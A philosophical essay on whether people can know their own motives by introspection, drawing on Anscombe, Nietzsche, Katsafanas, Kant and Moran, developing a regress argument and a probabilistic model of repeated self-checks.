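# Introspection, knowledge of one's own motives, and the regress problem

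## Motives, drives and introspection

A motive is a psychological state that helps to cause an action and explains why the agent did it, as gratitude might explain a gift. People identify their own motives mostly by introspection, which means forming a judgement about one's own mind by attending to it, without relying on one's behaviour or on other people. Philosophers have long disagreed about how far to trust such judgements, and psychologists have been testing them in experiments since the 1970s. The regress problem arises even without experimental evidence. Introspecting is itself something a person does, so a motive she has not noticed may influence it, and may also influence any check she makes for that influence.

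In *Intention*, the British philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe (1957) describes a case that illustrates most of the distinctions needed for this subject. A friend asks a woman why she signed a petition, and she answers by admiringly describing what its promoter has done. She adds that she knows this is "not a ground for signing it", but she is sure it was one of the things that most influenced her.

The signer is distinguishing two meanings of "reason". A justifying reason counts in favour of an act. If the petition asks for a safer road crossing, for example, the danger of the present one is a justifying reason to sign. A motivating reason is the consideration on which the agent acts, whether or not it justifies the act. Hers was that this man, with his record, was behind the petition, and she admits that this did nothing to support what the petition asked for. Her motive was admiration, the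 state of mind that made his record matter to her.

Causes form a wider class than motives. If the signer would have walked past had rain not driven her under the awning where the table stood, the rain helped cause her signature, but it was not a motive. Some causes inside the mind are not motives either. Being startled can explain why someone knocked a cup off a table, but she did not do it for a reason. Jeff Speaks (2004), in *A guide to Anscombe's Intention, §§1-31*, distinguishes three kinds of "why" question. Someone who asks "Why?" may want evidence (why think there are french fries today? the sign lists them), a cause (why did the lights go out? a fuse blew) or an agent's reason (why did he leave the lecture? he needed coffee). "Why did you sign?" may be a request for a cause, a motivating reason or a justification, and a truthful answer to one of these can be a poor answer to another.

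Anscombe would reject the definition of a motive given above, because she holds that a motive "is not a cause at all". She distinguishes backward-looking motives, such as revenge on a brother's killer, from what she calls interpretative motives, such as friendship. The causal reading of the petition case comes from Pablo Hubacher Haerle's *On Self-Knowledge of Motives*, which argues for it using detective stories. The gardener can have a motive for the murder even though the butler did it, since "motive" in that sense means only that killing would have made sense for him. The signer makes the further claim that admiration did help cause her signature, so she is wrong if it played no part.

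That seems the natural way to hear her remark about what influenced her. A follower of Anscombe could insist that the signer is telling her friend how to understand the signature, not reporting how it came about, but then it is hard to say what would make her mistaken. Whether motives are causes also affects what counts as evidence. If they are, an experimenter can test what people say about their motives by changing the causes of their actions. If they are not, it is much less clear what such an experiment would test.

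According to Hubacher Haerle, a belief about one's motive counts as knowledge only if it picks out a real causal factor in the action and does so not just by luck. Suppose the signer believes that admiration for somebody lies behind every signature. If admiration did move her, her belief about this signature is true, but only by luck, because she would have believed the same thing had she signed to get rid of the man with the clipboard. Hubacher Haerle leaves open what exactly excludes luck, but one candidate is a reliable process that connects such beliefs with the actual causes.

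These conditions are weak because they allow a person to know her motive when she has identified only a cause that hardly mattered. Hubacher Haerle considers requiring a *relevant* causal factor, though he is not completely convinced that knowledge needs it. The signer claims more than the conditions require. She leaves room for several motives but ranks admiration among the strongest influences, so she could know that it influenced her and still be wrong about how much.

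### Drives

Some psychological states, usually called drives, last for much of a life and affect what a person notices. The most useful account of them comes from scholarship on Friedrich Nietzsche, who made them the centre of his psychology. Nietzsche writes that drives interpret the world, evaluate it and adopt perspectives on it. Some commentators take this literally and treat drives as small agents inside the person, which does little to explain agency because it assumes agents from the start. Others treat drives as no more than settled tendencies, but a settled tendency, such as scratching one's head while thinking, need not evaluate anything.

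In *Nietzsche's Philosophical Psychology* (2013), Paul Katsafanas looks for a position between these. On his reading, a drive is a disposition that induces an "evaluative orientation": it affects what stands out to the person, how she feels about it and which actions seem worth doing. The drive evaluates only in the sense that the whole person, under its influence, sees things as good or bad.

Hunger is the simplest example of the effect. A hungry woman notices every restaurant on a street where she would otherwise notice none. Katsafanas takes a subtler example from the philosopher and novelist Iris Murdoch. A mother, M, finds her son's wife, D, vulgar and tiresomely childish. Then M admits to herself that she is old-fashioned, perhaps a snob and certainly jealous, and she resolves to look again. Gradually she comes to see the same behaviour as spontaneous and youthful. Murdoch suggests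 imagining that D is absent or dead, so that the change can only be in M. M had seen D's gestures as rude from the start, rather than inferring that they were rude from neutral observations. Jealousy is a feeling, not a drive, but Katsafanas thinks that drives colour experience in the same way.

He also borrows from Freud a distinction between a drive's aim and its object. The aim is a kind of activity, such as aggressive activity for the aggressive drive, and it stays fixed because it distinguishes one drive from another. The object is whatever provides an occasion for that activity, and it varies. A habitually combative man takes a cashier's distraction as a snub, then on the way home takes a driver's pulling in front of him as an attack. If asked why he was rude in the shop, he will talk about the cashier, and he may be sincere. On this account, though, he was ready for a quarrel before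 he joined the queue, and the cashier's distraction explains only why he quarrelled with her in particular.

An ordinary desire often has a simpler history than a drive. Someone walking on a hot day sees an ice cream shop and wants ice cream. The sight produces the desire, and eating an ice cream ends it. A drive can become active with no such prompt, and satisfying it brings only a pause, as a meal puts off hunger for some hours. Philosophers disagree about how deep this contrast goes. In *Nietzsche's Philosophical Psychology*, an interview with 3:16 AM, the philosopher Mattia Riccardi says that Neil Sinhababu finds no substantial difference between Nietzsche's psychology and a Humean one, on which desires are what move people to act. Riccardi is not sure that Sinhababu is right. The answer may not matter much for self-knowledge, because if ordinary desires also influence what people notice,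 they cause the same problem for introspection as drives do.

The trouble is that an agent can be aware of what it is doing without knowing the purpose. Katsafanas traces this idea to eighteenth- and nineteenth-century writers on instinct, one of whom described a solitary wasp that stores grubs beside its eggs and leaves before they hatch. The wasp may have some awareness of gathering grubs, but it cannot know what the grubs are for. Arthur Schopenhauer applied the idea to human love. The lover knows he is pursuing this woman, plans the meeting with care, and expects boundless happiness from her, but according to Schopenhauer he does not know that the purpose of all this is reproduction.

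The lover is not a very convincing example of a hidden motive, because courtship could serve reproduction even if no wish to reproduce moves the lover. The combative man is a better example, since he is himself disposed to quarrel. But the general point holds without Schopenhauer's biology. A person can attend closely to what she is doing, and deliberate about it at length, without knowing why the considerations she weighs strike her as they do.

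### Did Nietzsche have a theory of drives?

Tom Stern (2015) argues in *Against Nietzsche's 'Theory' of the Drives* that Nietzsche had no coherent account of drives, and that nobody can reconstruct one without ignoring significant published passages. Stern finds contradictions about what drives are, how much anyone can know of them, and how they relate to conscious deliberation. Nietzsche calls revenge a drive in one place and an affect, roughly a surge of emotion, in another. He declares all actions "essentially unknown", yet he explains the conduct of particular famous people by their drives, in detail and with no sign of doubt. In *Daybreak*, conscious deliberation is a strong motive that competes with others to produce an action, but in *Twilight of the Idols* the will no longer moves anything.

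Stern accuses Katsafanas of dismissing the passages in which deliberation has no effect. He also suspects that talk of drives "making salient" certain features treats drives as small agents again. A writer can make a phrase salient by putting it in italics, but he has to have read the phrase and have some idea of how his readers will respond. If the claim is only that hungry people tend to notice food, Stern thinks it is far from what Nietzsche wrote.

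More sympathetic scholars concede part of this. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nietzsche* follows Riccardi in listing five features of drives: they have biological roots, they evaluate, a person feels them as urges, their aims are fixed, and they are closely tied to affects. But it grants that Nietzsche's remarks are scattered and fragmentary, and that any systematic account takes a good deal of reconstruction. It also calls the claim that drives evaluate arguably the most contentious of those it examines.

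Stern's case about the texts looks strong, but it matters less for the question about self-knowledge, for which the modest claim is enough. If hungry people notice food and combative people notice insults, and they often fail to see why, then introspection may miss something important about their motives, whatever Nietzsche meant. Stern allows that two coarse claims run through the writings, namely that people act as a result of competing drives and that conscious deliberation does not accurately reflect the competition. According to Stern, Nietzsche was attacking a view that Stern calls Socratic, in which a person weighs his options correctly, does what he thinks right, and afterwards can plainly see what moved him. Contradictions in Nietzsche do not settle whether people can see this.

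However, one of Stern's complaints applies beyond Nietzsche. Anyone who claims that drives are hidden from the people who have them needs to explain how he found out about them.

### Having a motive and acting on it

Introspection excludes some ordinary ways of learning about oneself. If M concludes that she is jealous because her husband tells her so, or because she notices how often she invents reasons to cancel Sunday lunch, she has learned something about her own mind, but not by introspection. The definition does not imply that attending to one's mind resembles looking at something with an inner eye.

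The signer may well discover by introspection that she admires the promoter, but it is much less obvious how she could discover in the same way that admiration moved her to sign. She might admire him warmly and have signed because the friend beside her had just done so. Similarly, a gardener might want his employer dead on the night the butler kills him, though the gardener's motive did not produce the killing. Signing out of admiration may feel different from signing because a friend did, but it would take an argument to show that it must. The first of Hubacher Haerle's conditions concerns what produced the act, so a correct report that the signer admired the promoter does not meet it.

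People can also act on a motive without knowing that they have it. Speaks points out that someone who deceives herself may act intentionally while holding false beliefs about why she does so. M, before she looks again, may be a milder case. Suppose she avoids D and explains that D is rude. She may be stating her motivating reason accurately, since D's supposed rudeness is what she has in view when she stays away. But she leaves out the jealousy that makes D seem rude to her. That jealousy is part of the etiology of her action, its causal history including the motives she has not noticed. It is a separate question whether she would still approve of avoiding D if she knew this history (equilibrium) or would stop approving (disequilibrium).

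### Kant's duty of self-knowledge

Immanuel Kant thought that the moral worth of an action depends on its motive. A grocer who charges everyone a fair price because honesty is good for trade does nothing wrong, but his honesty has no moral worth. Kant held that people have a duty to know "whether the source of your actions is pure or impure". A pure source is respect for duty itself, without any self-interest. As Katsafanas notes, Kant also thought that people can never be certain which motives they are acting on. He also accepted that nobody can have a duty to do something they are unable to do.

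These three views conflict only if knowing a motive requires being certain of it. Hubacher Haerle's two conditions do not require certainty, because a belief can be true, and not just by luck, while leaving some room for doubt. If beliefs about motives were so unreliable that even the true ones were true by accident, that would threaten the duty, but Kant's doubt does not go that far. Whether people can know their motives matters for more than moral credit. Hubacher Haerle argues that people who cannot know them may also be unable to predict and control what they do.

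The grocer who tries to do this duty has a personal interest in the result, since he would like to find that he is honest for honesty's sake. Hubacher Haerle counts this wish to look good, even to oneself, among the main reasons motives are hard to know. Doubt about one's motives was already commonplace in Nietzsche's day, as Katsafanas observes, but Nietzsche added that when a person steps back to examine one of her drives, another drive may be directing the examination.

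## The regress argument

If another drive may be directing a person's self-examination, she can try to identify it and allow for it. But identifying it requires a further examination, which a motive she has not noticed may also influence. Whether this regress makes it impossible to know one's own motives depends on how much a person must know about an examination before she can rely on its result.

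### Equilibrium and disequilibrium

Katsafanas says that an agent who approves of her own action is in equilibrium if learning more about the motives that caused the action would not undermine her approval, and in disequilibrium if it would. In *Nietzsche's Account of Self-Conscious Agency* (2016), he gives nearly the same definitions for "Nietzschean Unity" and "Nietzschean Disunity", with drives and affects in place of motives. One of his examples of disunity is a Christian who thinks he is committed to compassion but is covertly acting on a desire for dominance.

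Both definitions concern what the agent would think if she knew more, so she can be in either condition without knowing it. Katsafanas points out that unity requires neither extensive self-knowledge nor any deliberation before acting.

*Autonomy, Character, and Self-Understanding* (2013) contains his best example of disequilibrium, a driver to whom everyone else on the road seems hostile. They cut in front of him, block his way, and slow down or speed up at just the wrong moments. He thinks they deserve the horn, so he approves of sounding it. Then he notices that other people drive the same streets without being constantly angry. He begins to wonder whether his irascibility is distorting what he sees, and he comes to disapprove of it. The next time a car seems to cut in, he still sees an insult at first and gets ready to sound the horn. Then he realises that his anger is producing this impression,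 and the manoeuvre no longer looks like a good reason to sound the horn.

Before the discovery he was in disequilibrium, because his approval depended on not knowing why the other drivers seemed so provoking. He may stay angry after the discovery, and may even sound the horn, but he would then be acting against his own judgement.

An agent would still approve of many influences on her judgement if she learned of them. A father knows that his love for his daughter affects how he sees any situation involving her, and that a stranger would see it differently, but he embraces love's influence. A climber may realise that a steep cliff attracts her only because she is adventurous, and still want to climb it just as much. So learning that a motive has shaped a judgement does not always discredit the judgement.

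Katsafanas describes discoveries like the driver's as highly reflective. The person has to recognise that he is in a certain state of mind, notice that it affects how the world looks to him, and see that the world would look different if he were in another state. But the driver's first clue was the behaviour of other people. If he had only looked inward, he might have kept thinking he had good reason to be annoyed, because this sort of anger makes a person see things that seem to justify it. Katsafanas compares it to a child's fear after a frightening story at a campsite. The fear makes the child notice leaves rustling and hear them as a threat, and the threat then seems to justify the fear. Even if the child notices that he is afraid, he will probably think the woods are the cause.

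### Does reflection suspend a motive's influence?

John Locke believed that people can suspend their desires while they examine them, and many followers of Kant hold a similar view. Katsafanas (2014), in *Nietzsche and Kant on the Will*, separates three claims in this picture. Suspension is the claim that when an agent reflects on her motives for an act, she suspends their influence. Inclination is the claim that her motives incline her to act but don't necessitate what she does, so she could choose differently with the same motives. Choice is the claim that when she chooses one of two acts open to her, she typically does it. On Katsafanas's reading, Nietzsche accepts Inclination and Choice but rejects Suspension.

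Katsafanas rejects it too. His main example is a man who reflects on his jealousy. The man has noticed that Sarah came home a little late, got off the phone rather quickly last night, and has lately seemed withdrawn. He steps back and asks whether he has any reason to be jealous, and he finds plenty, because to a jealous man the call seems furtive and the lateness suspicious. If these impressions were accurate, they would justify his jealousy. His reflection vindicates the jealousy because the jealousy still affects what he notices and how much weight he gives it. Katsafanas remarks that Othello does not lack reflection either.

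The example refutes only part of what Locke and the Kantians had in mind. The jealous man does pause where he might have lashed out, but he fails to suspend the influence of jealousy on his deliberation. The pause may be very useful for self-control. It is much less useful to someone who wants to know why she acted, because the motive that moved her may still be affecting her view of the evidence.

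Section 109 of Nietzsche's *Daybreak* is the source of the thought that another drive may be directing a person's self-examination. When someone steps back from a drive, Nietzsche writes, the intellect is "only the blind instrument of another drive". Jealousy distorts a person's view of her own jealousy, but a rival drive may not distort her view of the drive she is examining. Someone whose ambition makes her impatient with her own laziness may see the laziness very clearly. The worry is that she will exaggerate it or not think to ask about the ambition.

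Section 119, which Katsafanas quotes at length, concerns the material that people reflect on. Nietzsche asks why one night's dream is tender and the next night's adventurous, although the sleeper receives much the same stimuli: the motions of the blood, the pressure of the bedclothes, the sound of church bells. He answers that a different drive was seeking expression each night and produced a different interpretation of them. He then claims that drives do this in waking life too, but with less freedom. If so, a person's motives affect how a situation looks to her before she begins to reflect on it.

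This is a weak argument about dreams, because a sleeper's memories of the day also change from night to night. Extending it to waking life needs care, since what people see when awake depends much more closely on what is in front of them. Katsafanas concedes this and takes Nietzsche to mean that drives create dreams but only colour waking experience, which is enough for the driver's case.

In addition to Nietzsche's case against Suspension, Katsafanas (2011) argues in *Activity and Passivity in Reflective Agency* that philosophical arguments and results from empirical psychology count against it. He considers Suspension the crucial claim of the three, because philosophers need it to support the idea that people are most active when they reflect.

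However, the examples do not show that reflection always fails. Katsafanas himself says that it "typically" fails to suspend motives, and that their influence is easiest to detect in retrospect. The jealous man later sees that his rage was unwarranted and that he had been taking harmless facts as proof. Anyone who uses his story as evidence relies on this later judgement. If people could never judge their own motives correctly, there would be no reason to believe the man when he says that jealousy misled him.

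A sceptic will reply that the later judgement is open to the same suspicion. Perhaps the man now calls his jealousy groundless because he wants Sarah back. He could examine that possibility too, but the same wish may affect how he examines it.

### The argument in three premises

The argument below generalises the sceptic's reply. It is a reconstruction that combines Katsafanas's definitions with Nietzsche's suspicion of self-examination.

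1. Judging what one's motives are is itself something a person does from motives, and she may not have noticed them.
2. Such a judgement gives her knowledge only if it would survive her learning what those motives were.
3. Only further introspection can establish that it would survive.

The woman believes that she signed the petition because she admired its promoter. If the premises are true, then to know this she has to establish that her belief would survive her learning why she formed it. To do that, she must make a second introspective judgement, about her motives for the first. The second judgement also gives knowledge only if it would survive her learning why she made it, so she needs a third, and so on. She can make only finitely many judgements, so she never knows why she signed.

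The word "survive" adapts the idea of equilibrium, which concerns approval of an action. Here it means that the person would still think her grounds supported her judgement. A judgement can survive in this sense even if she disapproves of what led her to make it. For example, the signer might learn that she examined her motives out of vanity, because she likes to think of herself as a searching person. She might disapprove of this and still see that her conclusion was well founded.

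The argument also depends on an unstated assumption, that a person does not know her motive unless she can certify that she knows it. For her to know her motive, her judgement must be one that *would* survive, whereas the claim about introspection concerns how she could *establish* that it would. A regress follows only if she has to establish it, and no premise requires this. In Katsafanas's terms, an agent can be in equilibrium without having checked that she is.

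### Is judging an action?

Motives, as defined earlier, help cause actions. If judging is not an action, it has no motives in this sense, and the regress might not start.

Some philosophers think that judging is not an action. Galen Strawson holds that people do very little of their own thinking. According to *Strawson's Case for Mental Passivity* (Seli, 2017), the only mental events he counts as actions are volition and catalysis, his term for preparing the mind to receive thoughts. On this view the signer can ask herself the question, but the answer comes to her as a half-forgotten name might. *The activity of reasoning* replies to other sceptics, who observe that people do not decide on their judgements or make them as a result of prior intentions. These sceptics seem right about that, since nobody can judge that she acted from gratitude just because she has been offered money to judge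 so.

The defenders of mental agency mostly agree that people cannot judge at will, but they deny that this makes judging passive. *Forms of being active* (2010) summarises Pamela Hieronymi's distinction between two forms of control. People exercise managerial control when they act on something to produce an effect, as when they move a chair. They exercise evaluative control over an attitude by reconsidering the question the attitude answers. The signer has evaluative control over her belief about her motive because she can ask again whether her motive really was admiration, without standing back from the belief and manipulating it.

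Whichever side of this dispute is right, motives can influence a judgement in other ways. Even Kieran Setiya, whom *Husserl on Epistemic Agency* cites as a critic of stronger claims about agency over belief, accepts that people can gather evidence, ask others, imagine possibilities and run through arguments. These are actions, and people do them from motives. A woman who would like to have acted generously may stop thinking about her gift as soon as a generous motive comes to mind, while one who would rather not have acted generously may keep thinking until she finds a worse motive. Neither has to decide what to believe. The driver's anger affected how other cars looked to him without his doing anything.

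So the first premise should be weakened to say that a person's motives may influence her judgements about her motives, whether or not judging is an action. This doesn't imply that they always do, or that a judgement they influence is false. For example, a man may go over his part in a quarrel very carefully because he wants to apologise for the right thing. His motive strongly influences the examination and probably makes it more accurate.

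A person may also sometimes know her reason for doing something in the course of deciding to do it, without examining her motives. The regress argument, as stated, does not apply to such knowledge.

### Does knowing require certifying that one knows?

Reliabilists about knowledge would reject the extra assumption. On their view, a true belief counts as knowledge if a reliable enough process produced it, and the believer need not know that the process is reliable. A woman who recognises her sister's voice on the phone knows who is calling, even if she has never wondered how accurately people recognise voices. Similarly, the signer knows why she signed if her belief about her motive is true and a reliable process produced it. Hubacher Haerle's conditions allow the same answer, since a reliable process is one way to exclude luck.

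Internalists think that a person also needs some access, on reflection, to what makes her belief a good one. *Agent-Awareness in Reflective Knowledge* traces one motivation for internalism to a desire for a kind of self-knowledge. It also discusses Ernest Sosa, who distinguishes the knowledge a person has just by believing accurately and skilfully from reflective knowledge, which also requires a well-founded view of her own belief. Someone might therefore grant that the signer has the simpler kind but insist that only reflective knowledge of one's motives is worth having.

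But this demand need not produce a regress. Suppose the signer knows reflectively that admiration moved her, because she also has a true and reliably formed belief that her judgement was sound. That second belief can be knowledge of the simpler sort. She would need a third belief only if every belief that supports reflective knowledge had to be reflective knowledge itself. That is a much stronger requirement, and it would make it hard to explain how people know anything, even everyday facts.

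I think the more serious difficulty for the reliabilist is that the signer's knowledge depends on whether introspection is in fact reliable about motives. The cases of the driver and the jealous man are reasons to doubt that it is. People may also misjudge its reliability because of what psychologists call the introspection illusion, a tendency to trust one's own introspection too much. So reliabilism can show that a person does not need an endless series of checks to know her motives, but it cannot show that she knows them, which is an empirical question.

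Evidence against reliability can also take knowledge away from someone who would otherwise have it. Suppose a woman correctly identifies her sister's voice on the phone, but has just heard that a skilled mimic has been calling people all morning. Many reliabilists would say that she no longer knows who is calling until she has dealt with this possibility. A person who has caught herself giving flattering explanations of her conduct seems to be in much the same position the next time she gives one.

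Even so, she has a particular doubt to answer, and she may be able to answer it by checking whether the flattering explanation predicts what she did when nobody was watching. The regress argument, by contrast, relies on the bare possibility that some motive has misled her. It would be strange if that possibility destroyed her knowledge of her motives, since the possibility of a lookalike does not stop people from recognising their sisters.

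### Can outside evidence help?

It is false, as it stands, that only further introspection can establish whether a judgement would survive. The driver got his first clue from people who drove calmly down the same streets. In another of Katsafanas's examples, a man torn about his relationship with Jill talks to his friend Jim, who helps him see his troubles differently. Katsafanas adds that literature can help in a similar way, because a reader of *Othello* sees how much significance a handkerchief can have for a jealous man. None of this is introspection, though some of it prompts people to introspect.

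The sceptic can respond that a person still has to interpret outside evidence, and that she has the same motives as before when she does. The irascible driver might have decided that the calm drivers were too stupid to notice the insults. A jealous man may take a friend's reassurance as a sign that the friend is helping to deceive him. Outside testimony can also be false, as Iago's was when he spoke to Othello.

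This shows that outside evidence is fallible, but it also extends the argument beyond introspection. If the problem is that someone with motives must interpret every piece of evidence, then it affects all judgement, including judgements about chemistry. A chemist who wants her hypothesis to be true has to interpret her own readings, yet few people conclude that she can never know the result of an experiment. If the sceptic's argument works only by casting doubt on everything, it gives no special reason to doubt introspection.

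A difference of degree still counts against introspection. A chemist can ask a colleague who does not care about the hypothesis to take the readings again, but nobody else can introspect for the signer. A friend can watch what she does, remember what she said, and point out that she had never mentioned the promoter before that afternoon. But if she relies only on introspection, she has to make every check herself, with the same stake in the answer each time.

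### Harmless and harmful regresses

A regress is a problem when each member depends on the next for something it is supposed to have. Some endless series are harmless. If it is raining, then it is true that it is raining, it is true that this is true, and so on forever. This series is harmless because the rain does not depend on any of the later truths.

Letters of reference show the difference. Suppose an employer will consider a letter only after receiving another letter that vouches for its writer. If she applies this rule to every letter, she will never consider any. Suppose instead that she will consider a letter unless she has reason to doubt its writer, in which case she asks about him. She could then ask about the writer of any letter, and about whoever vouches for that writer, but she will usually not need to.

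Similarly, in self-examination one can always ask what motives lie behind one's latest judgement about one's motives. This regress does harm only if the judgement must be certified by an answer to that question before it can count as knowledge.

Gilbert Ryle (1949), in *The Concept of Mind*, describes a similar regress, which he thought harmless. A person can comment on what she is doing, and she can then comment on her comment, but no comment can be about itself. So whenever she tries to give a complete account of herself, her latest act is missing from it. Ryle uses this to explain why "I" seems to refer to something elusive. Although each new comment is itself left out, she can always describe it in the next one, so Ryle does not conclude that any part of a person is permanently hidden.

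Ryle's regress makes self-knowledge incomplete, but it gives no reason to distrust the self-knowledge a person already has. A diarist who cannot record the writing of her last sentence may still be right about what she did on Tuesday. The regress about motives is more troubling because the unexamined motive may have distorted all her earlier judgements about herself. The sceptic therefore needs some reason to suspect distortion, in addition to the fact that one judgement always goes unexamined.

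A related regress concerns the number of motives. On Katsafanas's reading, Nietzsche thinks that however many motives a person uncovers for an action, she could always uncover a deeper layer or distinguish more finely among those she has found. If so, nobody ever has the full list. But the signer can still know that admiration was among her motives, just as a historian can know one cause of a war without knowing them all. The endless layers are more of a problem for equilibrium. A person might approve of her action given what she knows, disapprove on learning of a deeper motive, and approve again after the next discovery. It would then be unclear which verdict counts.

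Two other regresses come from the philosophy of action. Harry Frankfurt (1971), in *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person*, argued that people differ from other animals in having desires about which of their desires should move them. An addict who wants the drug, but wants not to be moved by that desire, sides with the second desire. Gary Watson (1975), in *Free Agency*, objected that the second desire is only another desire. If the addict's craving does not represent what he really wants just because he has it, it is hard to see why the second desire should. Frankfurt could appeal to a third desire in support of the second, but the same question would arise again, and stopping at any particular level would look arbitrary.

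Watson's objection concerns authority and the regress about introspection concerns evidence, but in both, moving up a level achieves nothing by itself. If the signer's first judgement about her motives is suspect because a motive may have influenced it, her judgement about that judgement is no more reliable merely because it came later and has a more abstract subject.

Frankfurt's later reply, in *Identification and Wholeheartedness* (1987), applies to both. He compares a person examining his desires to someone checking a sum, who repeats the calculation, perhaps in a different way, until he is confident that further checking would give the same answer. Stopping then is not arbitrary, even though he could continue. This is a sensible account of arithmetic, but whether it works for motives depends on whether the checks are as independent as two different ways of adding a column of figures.

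The last of these regresses threatens the idea that acting for a reason requires reflection. Suppose a person must reflect on a reason and endorse it before she can act for it. People also reflect and endorse for reasons, so she would first have to reflect on and endorse those reasons, and she could never begin. Peter Railton's *How to Engage Reason* (2004) and Nomy Arpaly and Timothy Schroeder's *Deliberation and Acting for Reasons* (2012) raise worries of this kind. The usual conclusion is that people must be able to respond to some reasons without first endorsing them, as when someone catches a falling glass.

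Davia (2019), in *Reflection Without Regress*, accepts that lesson but denies that it makes reflection unimportant. He argues that agents can take ownership of the reasons for which they act, and that reflection has a central role in this. A similar point could be made about motives. A person may know why she acted without having checked her judgement, but checking may still give her something she lacked, such as the ability to answer a friend who doubts her. The parallel is limited, though, because taking ownership of a reason is partly up to the agent, while she has no choice about whether admiration moved her to sign.

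### Stopping the checks

If the checks have to stop somewhere, they could stop at a foundation, meaning a judgement that a person may accept without further support. The obvious candidates are judgements about present feelings, such as that one is in pain. Few people think they need to check these for hidden motives. But such judgements do not identify motives, because the signer can know that she admires the promoter without knowing that admiration moved her to sign.

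A more modest foundation would be a presumption in favour of one's own judgements. The signer would be entitled to believe that admiration moved her unless she had a particular reason to doubt it. The sensible employer treats letters this way, and the approach seems right for trivial cases, such as a man's impression that he went to the kitchen because he wanted a drink. It is less attractive when people have a strong interest in the answer, as they do when they ask whether they were being generous, because the presumption would then protect the judgements that most need checking.

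The alternative is to settle for coherence. No judgement is then basic, and the signer should believe that admiration moved her if this fits well with everything else she believes about herself. She had spoken warmly of the man that morning, she signs few petitions, and she felt pleased when he thanked her. These facts support her belief, but the jealous man's beliefs also fit together well. The late arrival, the short phone call and Sarah's distant manner all point the same way because his jealousy affected how he saw each of them. Agreement between pieces of evidence strongly supports a belief when they have separate origins, but one motive shaped all of his, so their agreement gives his belief very little support.

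Suppose the signer starts with no idea whether admiration helped to move her, so she gives it a probability of 0.5. She then asks herself several times whether it did. Each check is 80% accurate, so she answers "yes" four times in five if admiration did move her and one time in five if it did not. If the checks are independent, a few should be enough, since one "yes" raises her confidence to 0.8 and three in a row raise it to about 0.98.

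The calculation changes if there is also a 10% chance that a single drive, perhaps a desire to think well of herself, makes her answer "yes" every time, whatever the truth. The probability of *n* "yes" answers in a row is then 0.9 × 0.8ⁿ + 0.1 if admiration did move her, and 0.9 × 0.2ⁿ + 0.1 if it did not. Because she began at 0.5, her confidence after *n* such answers should be the first probability divided by the sum of the two. After one "yes", this is 0.82 ÷ (0.82 + 0.28), or about 0.75.

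| "Yes" answers in a row | Confidence if the checks are certainly independent | Confidence with a 10% chance of the drive | Probability that the drive is at work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.18 |
| 3 | 0.98 | 0.84 | 0.30 |
| 10 | above 0.99 | 0.66 | 0.67 |
| 20 | above 0.99 | 0.52 | 0.95 |

Her confidence is highest after three checks. Each further "yes" lowers it back towards 0.5, because checks that are right only 80% of the time should sometimes disagree. Even if admiration did move her, ten independent checks would all come out "yes" only about 11% of the time, whereas the drive would always produce ten answers of "yes". A long run of agreement is therefore evidence that the drive is producing her answers, and if it is, they are no evidence of whether admiration moved her.

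These numbers support neither the sceptic nor someone who trusts introspection completely. A few checks help, and a person who stops at 0.84 has learned something, although many would hesitate to call it knowledge. But as long as every answer is "yes", further checks of the same kind will not raise her confidence above that. The highest confidence she can reach through an unbroken run of "yes" answers depends on how likely the drive is. If the chance were 1% instead of 10%, her confidence would peak at about 0.97, after four checks.

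Oddly, an occasional "no" would reassure her. The drive as described always produces a "yes", so nine answers of "yes" and one of "no" would take her confidence above 0.9999. This result deserves little weight, because a more realistic drive would make "yes" more likely but not certain, and a single "no" would then be weaker evidence against it. But it fits the ordinary thought that a person who never finds anything discreditable in her motives is probably not looking very hard.

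A check that the drive cannot affect would help more. Suppose the signer has answered "yes" ten times, so her confidence is 0.66. An eleventh "yes" would lower it to 0.64. If she instead asks a friend who is also right 80% of the time, and whose judgement the drive does not influence, his "yes" would raise it to about 0.89 and his "no" would lower it to about 0.33. He is no more accurate than she is when the drive is not influencing her, but his answer counts for more because it does not share the other ten answers' possible source of error. If he is relying only on what she has told him about her motives, though, he may just be repeating her answer.

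## Knowing one's reasons without inner observation

The regress argument concerns judgements that a person reaches by looking into her own mind. Many philosophers deny that this is how people usually learn why they act. Some think a person knows her reason for doing something because she decided to do it for that reason. Others think she works out her motives from evidence, much as she works out anyone else's. If either group is right, the regress may threaten only a kind of self-examination that people rarely do.

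Suppose a woman leaves a job in insurance to train as a social worker. When friends ask why, she says she wants to help people, and she does. But she also has a drive to take charge of other people's lives, which helped cause her choice. She has never noticed this drive and would disown it if she did.

### Deciding on a reason

Anscombe thought that people know some things about themselves without observation. A person can usually tell that her knee is bent without looking at it, and she also knows without observation what she is intentionally doing. Xu, who disagrees with Anscombe about observation, finds three claims in her account: an agent who is intentionally doing something knows that she is doing it, she knows it without observation, and her knowledge is "the cause of what it understands".

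The last claim is the hardest to understand, and it does not apply to the bent knee. Anscombe imagines a man who goes round town with a shopping list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. If the detective's record does not match the man's basket, the mistake is in the record, but if the shopping list does not match, the mistake is in what the man bought. An agent's knowledge of what he is doing is like the shopping list, because it guides the action.

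This suggests how someone could know her reason without evidence. The trainee filled in application forms so that she could become a social worker, and she wanted to become one so that she could help people. She knew these purposes because she was using them to decide what to do next, not because she watched herself filling in the forms and guessed what they were for.

*Understanding “Practical Knowledge”* accepts that an agent's knowledge of her action is practical but denies that she must always have it without observation. That seems right. A man who thinks he is painting a wall yellow may need to look at the wall to check, because someone may have filled the tin with white paint. But even if he is wrong about the colour, he can still know that he is painting the wall to brighten the room.

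Anscombe also thought that people know the causes of some of their movements without observation. Someone who jumps can often say at once that a face at the window made her jump. She knows what startled her, but she may have no idea why she startles so easily. A drive is more like her jumpiness than like the face, so the example doesn't show that people can know their drives in the same way.

The philosopher Richard Moran takes a similar approach to beliefs and other attitudes. He develops an observation by Gareth Evans, who noticed that when someone is asked whether she thinks there will be a third world war, she answers by thinking about the world, not about herself. It is puzzling that this works, since there could be a war that she does not expect. Moran explains that she is making up her mind rather than collecting evidence about her belief, and the conclusion she reaches is what she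 believes. If she concluded that war was coming and then had to investigate whether she believed it, it would be hard to see why she had deliberated.

Moran treats action similarly. A person who asks herself why she is doing something is usually asking what good reasons there are to do it, and she answers by making up her mind about that. The trainee considers that many families near her have nobody to turn to, and that she stays calm in a crisis. If she decides to continue the training on these grounds, they are her reasons for continuing. She does not have to discover that they are, because she has just decided to act on them.

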